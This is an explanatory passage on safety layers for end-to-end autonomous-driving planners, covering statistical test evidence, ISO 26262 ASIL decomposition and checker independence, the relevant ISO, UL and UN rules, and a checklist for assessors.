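In their August 2026 survey of end-to-end driving, Guan and colleagues conclude that public evidence is mostly benchmark performance and that formal guarantees remain rare. They warn that a runtime filter can hide a planner's weaknesses. They ask researchers to report what triggers the filter, how often it intervenes, how it affects progress and comfort, and what share of dangerous plans a monitor catches.

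Companies may have such evidence internally, since Guan and colleagues excluded proprietary systems with too little technical detail from their survey and acknowledge that the public literature probably underrepresents industrial safety validation. But a regulator or buyer can't rely on evidence that nobody outside the company has examined. Companies can publish such evidence, as Vitelli and colleagues did when they reported how long their fallback was in control and what caused it to intervene.

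NVIDIA is more specific about test evidence than about its switching rule. In *NVIDIA Halos Safety Evaluation Framework* (2026), Topan, Anand and colleagues aim for "statistical guarantees", which means showing with a stated confidence that failures are rarer than a target rate. Their example targets include one false emergency braking at high speed per 10,000 hours and one serious conflict at a junction per 20,000 hours.

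To show the second with 95% confidence, a manufacturer needs about 60,000 hours without a failure. The overall target for fatalities, one in 10 million to 100 million hours, is far harder to show. Even for one in 10 million, 1,000 cars driving day and night would need almost three and a half years without a fatality. Topan and colleagues therefore combine road tests with simulation, and measure the simulator's errors by replaying real drives in it. After release, they continue to collect data from customers' cars.

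Such a result holds for one version of the software in one mix of traffic. It complements a proof, because road data can show how often drivers break the rules the proof relies on.

Topan and colleagues also caution against accepting a good overall rate without checking who bears the risk. They cite Philip Koopman's example of a car that is safer than human drivers on average but has most of its accidents with pedestrians in high-visibility vests. A safety layer could have the same problem if its detector works poorly on one type of road user.

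### Why a small checker helps with functional safety

Functional safety engineering deals with malfunctions, and ISO 26262 is its main standard for road vehicles. Engineers rate each hazard by how severe the harm could be, how often the car is in the relevant situation, and how well the people involved could control the hazard. These ratings determine an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) from A to D, where D requires the most rigorous development.

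A planner that can steer a car into oncoming traffic at speed would normally fall under ASIL D. A large neural network is very hard to develop to that level because nobody can trace its millions of parameters to individual safety requirements. ISO 26262 allows engineers to divide a requirement between redundant parts, so the checker and fallback can meet the ASIL D requirement while the network needs only ordinary quality management. This is probably the biggest practical benefit of a safety layer for a manufacturer.

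The division is valid only if the two parts are sufficiently independent, so that a single fault can't disable both. The high requirement also applies to everything the checker depends on, including its obstacle detection, computer, switch and brakes. The checker's rule may take a few hundred lines of code, but the detector it relies on can be far larger. If that detector is part of the planner's network, the network also has to meet ASIL D.

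NVIDIA's *Robotaxi and Autonomous Vehicle Safety* refers to "independent safety checks", and Waymo also calls its safety layer independent. Neither description lists what the planner and the layer share. A separate program that ran on the same chip and used the same object list as the planner would be only weakly independent.

*A Formally Verified Fail-Operational Safety Concept for Automated Driving* (2020) notes that RSS assumes perfect perception and a driving system that never malfunctions, and therefore adds monitoring and a reaction to faults. Virtual machines, which separate programs running on the same computer, keep a fault in one program from spreading to another, but they can't protect against a loss of power or a blocked sensor.

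The layer can also cause a rear-end collision if it brakes for a false alarm at high speed, so engineers have to rate unintended braking as a separate hazard.

An ASIL D certificate for a component can also be misleading. NVIDIA states that the core of its Halos operating system complies with ASIL D. This supports the claim that software will run on time and that faults won't spread, but it doesn't show that a motion planner running on the system will produce safe plans.

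### What the standards and UN rules ask for

ISO 26262 covers faults such as a chip that corrupts a steering command. ISO 21448, which addresses the safety of the intended functionality, covers problems that ISO 26262 doesn't, such as a network that works as its developers built it but fails to recognize a pedestrian. A safety layer can help with both kinds of problem, so its documentation has to address both.

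| Document | What it asks of the manufacturer | Edition |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Rate hazards from malfunctions, assign integrity levels, and show that the design meets them | Second edition, 2018 |
| ISO 21448 | Find conditions in which a working system is unsafe, and show that the remaining risk is acceptable | First edition, 2022 |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Derive safety requirements for AI components and their data, and support them with an assurance argument | First edition, 2024 |
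| UL 4600 | Present a complete safety case for the autonomous vehicle and keep it current | Third edition, 2023 |

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. None of the four documents requires a mathematical proof of the kind discussed here, though such a proof can be a strong part of a safety case. UL 4600 doesn't prescribe a design, so a manufacturer may use a safety layer or argue for safety in another way. ISO/PAS 8800 is a publicly available specification, a provisional document that ISO must later renew, replace or withdraw.

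In their 2026 framework, Topan and colleagues still base a safety case on all four. They also report that TÜV Rheinland assessed the safety management planning and test strategy for NVIDIA's Level 4 system against the three ISO documents. Like Mobileye's audit, this assessment covered the company's plans for making the car safe, not whether the finished car is safe.

The UN regulations are different because countries that apply them can block the sale of a car that doesn't comply. Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping on motorway-type roads at up to 130 km/h. The system must not cause any reasonably foreseeable and preventable collision, and it must bring the car to a safe state if the driver doesn't respond to a request to take over. Regulation 171 covers driver assistance, in which the driver remains responsible. The United States doesn't use this approval system, and manufacturers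 there certify their own vehicles against federal standards.

A broader UN regulation for automated driving systems was due for a vote in June 2026. The drafts combine an audit of safety management, a safety case, tests, and monitoring after release. An assessor should confirm which text is in force in the country of sale, since the UN forum adopts a regulation on one date and it applies to new cars on another.

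UN Regulation 156 covers software updates. The manufacturer has to identify the software in each car and determine before an update whether the update affects an approved system. If it does, the manufacturer has to involve the approval authority before releasing it. A new planner has to go through this process even if a proof treats the planner as a black box.

### A checklist for an assessor

1. Ask for the guarantee in one sentence. It should name the event the layer rules out, what other road users may do, and how long the guarantee lasts. "The layer improves safety" is too vague to test. If the manufacturer offers a failure rate instead of a proof, ask for the hours, the traffic and the confidence level behind it.

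2. List every assumption, how the car detects that it no longer holds, and what the car then does. If the proof uses braking at 8 m/s², the layer needs a way to recognize a wet road and lower that figure. For an assumption the car can't monitor, such as whether a hidden driver obeys the speed limit, the manufacturer should show how often people violate it.

3. Add up the worst-case delays from the sensor measurement to the braking force, including the wait for new data. The total must not exceed the delay in the safety calculation. Then overload the computer and stall the check on purpose. The car should execute its stored manoeuvre by the deadline.

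4. Draw up a list of everything the planner and the layer share, including sensors, detections, maps, clocks, power and chips. Disable or corrupt each item in turn while the planner proposes a dangerous trajectory. If the layer no longer stops the car, the manufacturer can't count the two as independent for that fault.

5. Test handovers in both directions, in bends, on wet roads, inside junctions and at top speed. Include a second fault while the fallback is driving and a scene in which the planner keeps repeating its rejected plan. For a Level 2 car, also test a driver who reacts late.

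6. Examine the intervention log with the episode counts, durations and causes described in the previous section. Choose the sample of interventions to review yourself, and add a sample of accepted plans from near misses to look for dangers the layer missed.

7. Agree in advance what happens when the network changes. The proof can stay if the checker, the fallback, their inputs and all assumptions are unchanged. The manufacturer still has to repeat the handover tests and measure interventions, collisions and travel time again. If the update changes anything the checker uses, such as lane boundaries or object detections, the assessor has to review the proof and the independence argument again before the new version drives on public roads.
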